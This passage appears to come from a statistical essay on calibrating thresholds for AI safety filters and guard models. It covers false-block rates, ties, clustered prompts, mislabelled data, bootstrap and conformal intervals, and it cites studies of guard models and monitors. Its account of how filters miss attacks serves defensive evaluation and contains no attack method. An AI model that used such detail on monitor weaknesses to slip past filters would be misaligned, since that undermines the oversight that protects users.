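The planning rule is a good approximation. With 1,600 examples and a 1% target, the exact Beta range is 0.57% to 1.54%, slightly lopsided but close to the planned 0.5% to 1.5%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates exact minimum sizes for some larger targets. A 95% probability of staying within one percentage point of 5% requires 1,806 examples, while the planning rule gives 2,000.

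The example service falls short of 1,600 even at its 1% target. If it moved to 0.1%, which Berlin treats as a practical level for automated action in AI security, the single highest score among its 1,000 prompts would determine τ. The realised rate could then be from about 0.003% to 0.37%, or 25 to 3,700 false blocks a day. A sample of 1,000 prompts is too small to set a threshold for a 0.01% target, because that would require a tenth of a prompt above the threshold.

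Refining the choice of rank helps very little. A threshold set at the r-th highest of n benign scores has a mean realised rate of r/(n+1), slightly below the sample rate of r/n, and statisticians have several corrections for the difference. In Berlin's example of 50,000 benign examples and a 0.1% target, the correction changes the rate by a relative 0.6% or so, while the relative sampling error is about ±28%. Cisco, where Berlin works, gives the 16/p rule in a blog post and says that only more benign data will make the estimate more precise.

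Berlin's own test came close to its targets partly by luck. In a single split of a fraud dataset, it set thresholds on 59,706 legitimate card transactions and checked them on another 139,315. The realised rate was 0.1005% for a 0.1% target and 0.0093% for a 0.01% target. But the first threshold depended on only about 60 calibration scores, and the second on about six. Allowing for counting error in the test set too, a typical error would be about 15% of the first target and about half of the second. Berlin's exact interval for the second rate, 0.0050% to 0.0160%, is a better guide to what another operator should expect.

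### The spread of τ itself

The Beta result describes the false-block rate. To find how far the number τ moves, an operator also needs f(τ), the density of benign scores at the threshold. Lowering τ by a small amount d raises the false-block rate by about f(τ) × d, so a change in the rate corresponds to a change in τ that is 1/f(τ) times as large. For a target rate α and a large sample, the variance of the realised rate is about α(1−α)/n. Dividing by f(τ)² gives the variance of the threshold:

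Var(τ) ≈ α(1−α) / (n f(τ)²)

A threshold for a low false-block rate sits where benign scores are sparse, so f(τ) is small. Neighbouring scores there are far apart, and moving up or down by one rank changes τ a lot. On the bell curve used earlier for benign scores, the density at τ = 2.33 is 0.027, and with 1,000 prompts the standard deviation of τ is about 0.12. At the middle of the curve, the density is 0.40 and the standard deviation of the sample median is only 0.04, even though the share of scores above a fixed point fluctuates five times as much there as at 2.33.

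The shift in the threshold, τ, also changes how many attacks the filter detects. As τ falls from 2.59 to 2.12, the realised false-block rate rises from 0.48% to 1.70%. With attack scores centred on 3.17, the detection rate rises from 72% to 85%, and missed attacks fall from about 281 a day to 147. Two operators with the same filter, traffic and procedure could differ nearly twofold in missed attacks because they drew different benign prompts.

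Unlike the Beta result, the variance of τ depends on the scale of the scores. One filter's τ may therefore vary less than another's only because its scores are on a more compressed scale, as happens near 1 when log-odds are converted to probabilities.

### A comparison with repeated splits

A watermarking experiment provides a check on the theory. A watermark here is a statistical pattern that a provider plants in a model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the model's output. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) builds such a detector for a model that describes images. The detector's threshold is set by the same procedure as a safety filter's, with unwatermarked responses in place of benign prompts.

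One experiment set a threshold with a target false-positive rate of 5% using 200 responses drawn at random from 1,000 unwatermarked ones, then measured the rate on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the measured rate averaged 4.84%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points and a range of about 2.4% to 8.6%.

For 200 calibration examples and r = 10, the Beta result gives a mean of 4.98% and a standard deviation of 1.53 points. The measured rates should vary slightly more, because 800 test responses give only an estimate of each realised rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this extra spread, and Marques' exact formula for a finite test batch gives an expected standard deviation of 1.71 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.82 points, but 20 splits are too few to distinguish this from the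 expected value.

The paper's abstract calls the variation "false-positive-rate drift", which could mislead, since nothing about the responses changed between splits. Ordinary sampling accounts for the whole spread. The experiment therefore does not measure how the threshold would behave on other images or questions.

The detection rate also varied at the 5% target, averaging 77.8% of watermarked responses with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. In one split reported at three targets, the 1% target produced a false-positive rate of 2.13%. That threshold depended on only two scores, and the Beta result then gives a 95% range of about 0.1% to 2.8% for the false-positive rate.

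### Tied scores

Suppose 30 of the service's 1,000 benign prompts share the top score of 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 blocks 3% of the sample and any higher threshold blocks none of it, so no threshold gives 1%. Ties like these limit which rates the operator can choose, though they do not reduce the number of independent prompts. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) makes this point generally, that coarse scores restrict the available operating points however well they rank. In Berlin's fraud data, 24 legitimate transactions shared the maximum score, so the lowest nonzero rate available was 0.04%.

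A guard model can have the same problem in a less visible form. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for several filters on 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Scores from gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard model, were bunched so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then changed some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of the harmful test requests changed verdict from run to run. Karne took a majority vote over three runs. False-positive targets of 5% and 10% produced actual rates of 4.0% and 7.2%, even on the prompts used to set the thresholds.

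The position of tied scores matters more than their number. In one experiment by Cooper and colleagues, 89.6% of the calibration scores were exactly zero, but the threshold was far above zero, and they prove that the Beta result still holds exactly over the range relevant to that experiment. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when scores tie at the threshold, the result becomes a one-sided bound. That bound applies to a rule that blocks only scores strictly above τ. A filter that also blocks scores equal to τ can exceed its target by the whole tied group, unless the operator counts the ties when choosing τ.

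*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* gives a simpler bound that holds even with ties anywhere in the scores, but it is very loose at low rates. With 1,000 benign scores and a 1% target, it guarantees only that the realised rate is at most 5.3%, with 95% confidence. When there are no ties, the Beta result gives a limit of 1.57% at the same confidence.

### Near-duplicates and repeat users

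Real prompt collections contain many near-copies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed repeated and templated prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, which reduced the number of English conversations from 777,000 to 295,000. Prompts from one template tend to get similar scores, so if the ten highest scores in a calibration set all come from one template, the threshold is based on something closer to one independent observation than ten.

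Several prompts from one user have a similar effect. A security researcher who contributes one prompt that looks like an attack has probably contributed others. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts built from templates:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per cluster (a user or a template), and ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster. For a threshold, ρ is the correlation in whether those prompts score at or above τ. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect.

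Suppose the service's 1,000 prompts come from 200 users with five prompts each, and ρ is 0.3. If one of a user's prompts scores above τ, each of that user's other prompts has about a 31% chance of doing so, compared with 1% for a random prompt. The design effect is 2.2, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 455 independent ones, of which between four and five would lie above the threshold. The 95% range for the realised rate widens from 0.48–1.70% to roughly 0.3–2.1%, or about 3,000 to 21,000 false blocks a day.

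Even a modest design effect is worth including. A design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). In the extreme case, where items in a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). The service's 1,000 prompts would then count as 200 observations, with two of them above τ.

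*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that putting an effective sample size into an exact formula gives only a first approximation. The average cluster size also understates the effect of clustering when one template supplies hundreds of prompts and most users supply one. It is safer to treat whole clusters as the unit of sampling. For example, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, computed its false-positive intervals by resampling the 24 request templates that produced its 192 legitimate test replies.

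Operators often respond by deleting duplicates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behaviour, kept at most five WildChat prompts with the same first 100 characters. Karne removed only exact duplicates, which would leave templated prompts that differ by a few words. But deletion changes what the threshold controls. If an automated client sends 2% of the service's benign requests, a threshold calibrated without its prompts might block 1% of distinct benign prompts and still block that client's entire 2%. For a target stated as a share of requests, it is better to keep duplicates in their natural proportion and account for the clusters when estimating uncertainty.

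### Wrong labels

An attack mislabelled as benign is likely to get one of the ten highest scores in the calibration set. If the service's set contains five such attacks, all above τ, then τ is really the fifth-highest benign score, and the actual false-block rate averages 0.5% instead of 1%. With the bell curves, the detection rate falls from 80% to about 72%, so the service misses about 76 more attacks a day.

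Cooper and colleagues measured such an effect in their memorisation test, which sets its threshold on texts supposedly absent from the model's training data. Twelve of their 5,000 texts (0.24%) were mislabelled and did contain training material, and ten of those had the highest scores. At the strictest setting, removing the twelve raised the share of texts identified as memorised, after subtracting expected false positives, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

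Stricter false-block targets are more vulnerable to attacks in the calibration sample. About one in 1,000 requests to the example service is an attack. If the service calibrates on raw traffic and treats all of it as benign, these attacks do little harm at a 1% target. At a 0.1% target, they are as common as the false blocks the target allows. With the bell curves, τ then settles near 3.27 instead of 3.09, and detection drops from 53% to about 46%.

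The opposite mistake, removing harmless prompts, pushes τ down. If a reviewer removes five harmless prompts from the top of the set because they look suspicious, the tenth-highest remaining score is the fifteenth-highest of the original 1,000, and the realised rate averages 1.5%. Automatic cleaning can have the same effect. Karne's benign pool left out conversations that WildChat marks as toxic, which is a sensible way to exclude attacks, but any harmless conversations this removed were probably among the most likely to trigger a filter. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger calibration set does not fix either mistake and only narrows the range of realised rates around the wrong value.

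## What can the bootstrap say about a threshold's uncertainty?

The Beta result gives the exact spread of the false-block rate, but it requires independent prompts and a threshold set by rank. It does not cover the detection rate, or a threshold that maximises F1. The bootstrap can often handle these cases, at least approximately. It treats the sample as the whole population, draws thousands of new samples from it, and repeats the operator's calculation on each one. The spread of the results estimates how much the calculation would vary between real samples.

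### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the example service has scores for 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 attacks. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 benign scores at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 attack scores in the same way.
3. Choose τ again from the drawn scores, with the same rule that set the original threshold, and record it.
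4. Measure the false-block rate and the detection rate at this τ on the prompts that were not drawn.
5. Repeat all of this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded thresholds is the interval for τ, and each error rate gets an interval in the same way.

Drawing the two groups separately keeps the number of attacks the same in every resample. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves that does this by default. In their experience, 10,000 resamples give a fair estimate of the second significant digit of an interval's ends, while the default of 2,000 gives only the first. Extra resamples do not narrow the interval, because its width depends on how many prompts the operator has.

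Step 4 uses left-out prompts because a threshold looks too good on the scores that determined it. With the 1% rule, the false-block rate on the drawn benign scores is about 1% in every resample. Each prompt has a 37% chance of being left out, so each resample leaves out about 368 benign prompts, and only three or four of them will score above τ. The rates from step 4 therefore vary more than the rates the filter would produce on heavy traffic. Their average is useful, but the Beta result is better for estimating the spread of the false-block rate.

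An operator with a separate test set can use it in step 4 instead. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) first resampled only the images used to set their thresholds, to see how far the thresholds moved. They then resampled those images and the test images together, to see how far the final results moved.

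The bootstrap works only if a program can carry out the rule that sets the threshold. If an operator reads logged prompts and adjusts the cutoff by judgement, the threshold is no less uncertain, but step 3 has no rule to rerun.

### Fixed and refitted thresholds

Many evaluators skip step 3. They choose τ once and resample only the test examples, so the resulting interval describes the filter's performance at that one cutoff. Choosing τ again in every resample gives an interval for the whole procedure, including the choice of τ. A claim such as "80% detection at a 1% false-block rate" needs this second interval.

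Suppose the service draws an unlucky calibration set and gets a τ of 2.12 instead of 2.33. With the bell curves used earlier, its filter blocks 1.7% of benign requests and 85% of attacks. A test on 1,000 attacks with τ fixed would give an interval of about 83% to 87%, which is correct for this filter. But the true detection rate at 1% false blocks is 80%, so the interval would be wrong if the operator reported it as an estimate of that rate.

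Robin and colleagues write that the two kinds of interval "answer different questions", and illustrate this with a clinical score for 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed cutoff of 4.5, the interval for the detection rate among patients with a poor outcome was 26.0% to 54.0%. At a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, it was 32.8% to 68.8%. The second interval is wider, but the two describe different points on the curve, so their widths aren't directly comparable. Robin and colleagues also warn against reporting the detection interval at a fixed cutoff without the matching interval for false positives.

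Work close to safety filters often resamples the test data while keeping the threshold fixed. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested whether clipping extreme word scores helps detectors of AI-written text. Their controlled study set each threshold on 500 human texts with a 5% false-positive target, then resampled the 2,000 groups of test texts without resetting the threshold. If the scores followed the two bell curves and detection was 80%, the omitted uncertainty from setting the threshold would be about three times as large as the uncertainty they measured. Their largest gains would probably hold up anyway, since clipping raised average detection by more than 20 points for four of seven detectors when a fifth of the text had been replaced at random. On a second benchmark, many gains were below half a point, and fixed-threshold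 intervals may be too narrow to judge those.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) state in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* that their intervals hold the thresholds fixed and omit the uncertainty from selecting them. The omission matters less in their case because they set thresholds on about 4,800 safe examples. With a 5% target, the average false-positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0% on new examples from the same benchmark, depending on the scoring method. On a different benchmark it was 16.2% to 17.4%, a shift that resampling the first benchmark could not have revealed.

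eval_toolkit's *Threshold selection*, a guide for software developers, recommends refitting when the choice of threshold is noisy, the results depend on the threshold, and the operator will choose it again on each new batch of data. It says that refitted intervals are often 1.5 to 2 times as wide, without giving data. The third condition is too narrow for published results. A paper that claims a detection rate at 1% false blocks should refit even if nobody will ever retune that filter, because the claim is about the 1% point and the sample only locates that point roughly.

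### The variance of a detection claim

A short formula gives how much wider the refitted interval is. Let α be the target false-block rate, TPR the detection rate, n₀ the number of benign prompts and n₁ the number of attacks. Let f₀(τ) and f₁(τ) be the densities of benign and attack scores at the threshold τ.

If τ is fixed, the only uncertainty in the detection rate comes from the finite sample of attacks, and its variance is TPR(1−TPR)/n₁. If the operator also estimates τ, the threshold has a variance of about α(1−α)/(n₀ f₀(τ)²), as in the previous section. Moving τ by a small distance d changes the detection rate by about f₁(τ) × d, so the variance of τ has to be multiplied by f₁(τ)². The benign prompts and the attacks are separate samples, so the two variances add:

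Var(detection rate) ≈ TPR(1−TPR)/n₁ + (f₁(τ)/f₀(τ))² × α(1−α)/n₀

For the bell curves with 1% false blocks and 80% detection, f₁(τ) is 0.280 and f₀(τ) is 0.0267, so their ratio is 10.5 and its square is about 110. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the first term is 0.00016 and the second is 0.00109. With τ fixed, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points, or 175 to 225 missed attacks a day for the example service. With τ refitted, it is about ±6.9 points, or 131 to 269 missed attacks a day.

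The second term makes up 87% of the variance, so most of the uncertainty in the detection rate comes from the benign prompts. Collecting more attacks barely helps:

| Benign prompts | Attacks | τ fixed | τ refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±6.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | ±0.8 | ±2.2 |

An evaluator who looks only at fixed-threshold intervals would spend the budget on attacks, which are usually harder to collect, and gain almost nothing.

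The theory behind the formula comes from medical statistics. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric and semiparametric estimation of the receiver operating characteristic curve*, derived the large-sample behaviour of an estimated ROC curve. Rufibach (2011), in *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates*, restates their result as a sum of two independent random parts, whose variances are the two terms in the formula above. The proof in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves* (2012) splits the error the same way, into the difference between the estimated and true detection rates at the estimated cutoff and the difference between the true rates at the estimated and true cutoffs. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that the second part does not arise when the cutoff is fixed.

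Statisticians have also used the bootstrap to build confidence intervals for the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*, developed such intervals because methods that assumed normal scores worked badly on other data and the existing alternatives had low power. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity* (2017) reports that bootstrap intervals had performed well against other methods, names a 2005 version as the best recommended until then, and proposes two alternatives. However, medical examples often use false-positive rates of 5% to 20%, and methods that perform well there may not do so at 1% or below.

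### Very strict targets

With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the bootstrap interval for τ runs from roughly the 17th-highest score in the original sample to the 5th-highest. Those ranks correspond to false-block rates of 1.7% and 0.5%, close to the exact Beta range. Ten scores above the threshold are therefore enough for a rough but usable estimate of the threshold's uncertainty.

With 1,000 prompts and a 0.1% target, τ is the highest score in the sample. That score appears in 63% of resamples, and these give the same threshold as the original. The rest give a lower one, because a resample cannot contain a score higher than the original maximum. A fresh sample of 1,000 prompts would have a higher maximum about half the time. The bootstrap interval therefore excludes the thresholds that about half of fresh samples would give, and adding more resamples does not change this.

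The variance formula also becomes unreliable here. Its interval of ±23 points for a detection rate of 53% at least shows a problem, but the formula assumes that the benign density is nearly constant over the distance τ is likely to move. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* requires the benign density to stay above some positive minimum over its whole range. A bell curve fails that condition in its tail, where strict thresholds lie.

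The usual remedy, apart from collecting more benign prompts, is to fit a smooth curve to the scores and read the threshold off it. Rufibach uses log-concave curves, a flexible family with a single peak that includes the bell curve. In simulations, bootstrap intervals based on these curves were shorter on average than the 2005 version and still covered the true value as often as they should. But a single-peaked curve will not fit the scores of a guard model that scores nearly every prompt at zero or one.

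The choice of curve can also change the estimate. When Robin and colleagues smoothed the ROC curve of their clinical score with a normal distribution, its AUROC fell by 5.1 points, because the score was not normally distributed. A different smoothing method raised it by 2.4 points, which was within the noise. At a 0.1% target with 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail. A bootstrap that refits the same curve every time will not reveal an error in that shape.

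### Prompts that come in clusters

When prompts come in clusters, such as all of one user's prompts, step 1 should draw whole clusters instead of single prompts. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) has 2,000 decisions, five for each of 400 cases, and draws whole cases. Li and colleagues keep each human text together with all its machine-written versions.

Resampling clusters works only if the operator can identify them. Sadib and colleagues had no patient identifiers for their thyroid images, so they resampled single images after checking for duplicates. If some patients contributed several different images, the resulting intervals are too narrow. A chat service usually knows which account sent a prompt, but one person can have several accounts, and many accounts can share one template. The method also needs enough clusters near the threshold. If three users sent the ten highest-scoring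 prompts, the resampled threshold depends mainly on how often those users appear in each resample, and the interval will be erratic.

A related choice is whether to keep the mix of data sources constant across resamples. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial guard, resamples separately within each combination of source and label so that rare kinds of prompt do not drop out. This makes the estimates steadier, but the intervals don't include uncertainty about the mix. A service that doesn't know what share of tomorrow's prompts will be code should not use these intervals for tomorrow's false-block rate.

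### Cutoffs that maximise F1 or Youden's index

Some operators choose the τ that maximises either F1 or Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false-block rate). The best cutoff in a sample is often a poor estimate of the best cutoff overall, because the index is nearly flat around its peak. The widely scattered depression-screening cutoffs described earlier came from this kind of search.

Suppose a candidate cutoff lies a small distance d from the true best one. Its true index is lower by an amount proportional to d², since the curve is flat at the top. The sample can hide this difference, because the measured indices of the two cutoffs also differ by chance. Only examples that score between the two cutoffs contribute to that chance difference. With n examples of each kind, their number is proportional to n × d, so the noise in the index is proportional to √(d/n). The wrong cutoff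 can win as long as the noise is at least as large as the true difference:

d² ≈ √(d/n), which gives d ≈ 1/n^(1/3)

Ignoring constants, the error in the cutoff is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size. To halve it, the operator needs eight times as much data, compared with four times for a threshold set at a quantile.

The ordinary bootstrap can fail for such a cutoff even with a large sample. It treats the sample as if it were the population, but the index computed from a sample moves in steps and has many small peaks, whereas the true index is smooth. Over distances comparable to the cutoff's estimation error, this unevenness is about as large as the true differences in the index. The resampled cutoffs therefore jump between the sample's accidental peaks, and their spread does not converge to the correct value as n grows.

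The index itself is much more stable than the cutoff. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, reports that a bootstrap interval for the index had performed satisfactorily, and proposes another interval that generally did better in simulations. But the two error rates can change a lot while the index stays nearly the same. On the bell curves, Youden's index peaks at τ = 1.58. With 1,000 examples of each kind, large-sample theory puts the chosen cutoff within about 0.2 of that peak in 95% of samples. The example service would block about 37,000 benign requests a day at 1.78 and about 83,000 at 1.38, yet the index at both cutoffs is less than one point below its maximum. The index is the detection rate minus the false-block rate, and it changes little here because both rates rise by similar amounts as τ falls.

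Smoothing helps here too, because it removes the accidental peaks. Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, proposed estimating the Youden cutoff from either the raw scores or smoothed densities. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) models the ratio of the two densities. It proves that, if the model is correct, its estimates of Youden's index and of the two error rates at the best cutoff converge at the ordinary square-root rate, even when some labels are wrong.

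Another remedy is to draw resamples much smaller than the original sample and rescale their spread by the cube-root rate, but the interval then depends on the resample size. An operator who cares about false blocks can avoid the problem by setting τ at a quantile of the benign scores.

### A wide interval in a routing study

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a wide threshold interval in *When to Trust the Map*. Their system matches records of software vulnerabilities in cars to a catalogue of attack techniques. It automatically accepts matches whose confidence score is at least τ, and sends the rest to an analyst or holds them back. For the strictest of three settings, they chose τ = 0.7431 using 62 vulnerabilities. A bootstrap on those 62 gave a 95% interval for τ from 0.428 to 0.942, which covers more than half the scale.

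They then applied thresholds from across this interval to 58 other vulnerabilities. The precision of the automatic matches stayed between 0.78 and 0.90. They conclude that the wide interval reflects a trade-off the operator can make rather than an unstable routing decision.

That is reasonable for precision, but precision is only part of the outcome. A range of 0.78 to 0.90 means between 10% and 22% of automatic matches were wrong, so the error share could more than double. The number of matches also depended heavily on τ. At 0.38, just below the interval, the system accepted 83 of 185 candidates, 23 of them wrong. At 0.7431 it accepted 49, 6 of them wrong, and analysts had 129 candidates to review instead of 95, a difference that would matter to an operator planning an analyst team.

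Precision also stayed steady partly because about 40% of all candidates were correct, so even a loose threshold accepted mostly good matches. In the example service, where attacks are rare, the share of blocks that are correct rises from 4.8% to 13% as τ moves across the 95% range for its calibration set, from 2.12 to 2.59. An attack that scores below a filter's threshold also goes straight to the model, without the analyst review that a match below the routing threshold usually gets.

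Sadib and colleagues found wide intervals, along with visible differences in workload. Their system recommends a biopsy, recommends against one, or sends the image to a radiologist. They set its three thresholds on 400 images in each of five data splits. One threshold, a quantile of the disagreement between models, was fairly stable, but the cutoff for recommending against a biopsy was unstable. In one split it was 0.045, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.294. They had searched for the largest cutoff with at least 98% benign images below it. Typically only about 35 of the 400 images would fall below such a cutoff, so a single malignant image among them is enough to break the 98% rule and move the threshold a long way.

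The share of test images sent to a radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3% across the five splits. Part of that range comes from differences between the trained models and between the test images, so the thresholds do not account for all of it.

### Intervals for guard models

A limited literature search found no published interval for the operating threshold of an actual guard model. *Gate AI* reports 95% bootstrap intervals for F1, precision, recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC, each from 10,000 resamples, but the procedure it describes recomputes these measures on resampled prompts without choosing the threshold again. If a filter's threshold τ comes from an explicit rule, an evaluator who has the calibration scores could produce the missing interval by rerunning that rule on each resample and recording the resulting τ.

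## What do conformal methods guarantee, and what do they leave open?

The bootstrap estimates how much a threshold would vary between samples. With conformal methods, the operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, such as flagging 1% of benign requests, and the method picks a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit, either on average or with a stated confidence. The guarantee holds for any filter and any distribution of scores, even with small samples, provided that future requests resemble the calibration set in a precise sense.

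### The split conformal threshold

Split conformal prediction needs a finished filter and n benign scores not used to train it. To limit the false-block rate to α, the operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest, sets the threshold τ to the score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, and blocks only scores strictly above τ. With 1,000 scores and a 1% limit, 1,001 × 0.99 is 990.99, so τ is the 991st-smallest score, or the tenth-largest. The example service already uses this threshold, except that a request scoring exactly τ now passes.

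The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration and future examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from unchanging traffic satisfy it. The filter blocks the next benign request only if nine or fewer of the 1,000 calibration scores are at or above its own. In any set of 1,001 scores, at most ten can have nine or fewer others at or above them. Under exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 scores, so the chance that the filter blocks it is at most 10/1,001, or 0.999%.

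The proof uses only the order of the scores, and it still holds when some of them tie.

### A guarantee for the threshold in use

The 0.999% is an average over possible calibration sets, and by the Beta result about 46% of sets give a realised rate above 1%.

An operator who wants 95% confidence in the threshold actually deployed needs a higher one. If τ is the r-th largest score, the realised rate exceeds 1% when fewer than r calibration prompts come from the top 1% of benign traffic. The number that do is binomial, with 1,000 draws and a 1% chance each:

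| τ | Chance that the realised rate exceeds 1% | Average realised rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth-largest score | 46% | 1.0% |
| Sixth-largest | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| Fifth-largest | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Fourth-largest | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The fifth-largest score is the lowest threshold that keeps this chance under 5%. Its average false-block rate is 5/1,001, half the limit. Detection on the bell curves falls to about 72%, as in the earlier case of five mislabelled attacks. More data reduces this loss in detection. With 10,000 benign prompts, the operator can use the 84th-largest score, which gives an average false-block rate of 0.84% and detects about 78% of attacks.

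### The smallest usable samples

With too few prompts, even the largest score is not high enough. The chance that none of n prompts comes from the top α of traffic is (1−α)ⁿ, and when that happens, a threshold at the largest score blocks more than α. Keeping this chance at or below 5% requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−α)

The average guarantee needs only n+1 ≥ 1/α:

| Limit | Smallest n, average guarantee | Smallest n, 95% confidence |
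|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At the sizes in the last column, the average realised rate is about a third of the limit, so a filter calibrated on the minimum sample size detects much less than the limit would allow. The example service's 1,000 prompts are enough for a 1% limit, but at 0.1% they support only the average guarantee.

These sizes come from exact binomial probabilities, and cruder bounds need far more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound, adds the same margin to every measured rate, however low. In the form used in Kotte's *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the margin for 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points. Even if a threshold blocked none of the 1,000 calibration prompts, this bound could not show with 95% confidence that the rate is within a 1% limit. That would take more than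 18,400 prompts.

### An email filter with eleven scores

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested split conformal thresholds on phishing and spam. For each email they compute a conformal p-value, which is one plus the number of calibration scores at or above the email's score, divided by n+1. Blocking when the p-value is at most 1% is the same rule as above. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, tested on 3,911 legitimate and 4,080 unwanted ones, and compared the result with an ordinary threshold tuned on a validation set:

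| Scorer | Distinct scores | False blocks and detection, ordinary threshold | False blocks and detection, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small trained classifier | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds blocked under 1% of legitimate emails, but conformal theory probably contributed less than the comparison suggests. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that blocked at most 1% of them would almost never block 4% of similar emails. The overshoot more likely came from a group of tied scores at the cutoff, which the ordinary rule blocked and the conformal rule let through. Counting those ties when setting the ordinary threshold would have had much the same effect as using the conformal rule.

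Finer scores helped GPT-4o more than a better rule for setting the threshold could. When Bista and colleagues averaged its scores over three randomised runs per email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the conformal threshold caught 73.2% of unwanted emails at a false-block rate of 0.5%.

### What a limit on false blocks leaves free

The three email scorers all met the same limit on false blocks, but their detection rates ranged from 56% to 99.5%. The guarantee is calculated only from benign scores, so it would be the same whether every attack scored above τ and was caught or scored below τ and was missed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports that one detector design, at a 5% false-positive rate, caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe content, depending on which of six language models it was applied to.

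The limit does not keep τ stable either, because τ can cross a gap between neighbouring scores with hardly any change in the false-block rate. *Local Sparsity* gives an extra condition that rules this out. Near τ, moving the threshold by a small distance d must change the false-block rate by at least λ × d, for some fixed λ above zero. An error of w in the rate then moves τ by at most about w/λ. On the bell curve, λ is about 0.027 near τ = 2.33, so an error of half a percentage point allows a movement of about 0.19. An operator with ten scores above τ can hardly check the condition. Bounding the resulting change in the miss rate also requires a cap on how densely attack scores cluster near τ, and that bound does not limit how high the miss rate was to begin with.

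### Calibrating on attacks

To limit misses, the operator has to calibrate on attacks. Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to any loss between 0 and 1 that only rises, or only falls, as the threshold moves. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set out the rule for both kinds of error. In effect, the operator adds one imaginary worst-case example to the calibration set and picks the most permissive threshold whose average loss is still within the limit. For misses, that means the highest τ for which

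(missed calibration attacks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 1,000 attacks and a 20% limit, the filter may miss 199 of them. The filter here blocks scores at or above τ, so τ is the 200th-smallest attack score. The same rule applied to false blocks gives the split conformal threshold again.

To be confident in one particular threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each candidate τ and takes the highest τ whose bound is within the limit. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is the highest true miss rate that would still produce as few misses as were observed, or fewer, 5% of the time. With 1,000 attacks and a 20% limit, the operator can accept at most 178 misses. On the bell curves, τ falls from about 2.33 to 2.25, and false blocks rise from about 10,000 to 12,200 a day.

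The 95% confidence holds even when the operator tries many thresholds on the same attacks, because raising τ can only add misses. Let τ* be the point where the true miss rate reaches 20%. The operator exceeds that rate only by choosing a τ above τ*. In that case, the filter misses no more calibration attacks at τ* than at the chosen threshold, so the bound at τ* must also have been too low, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

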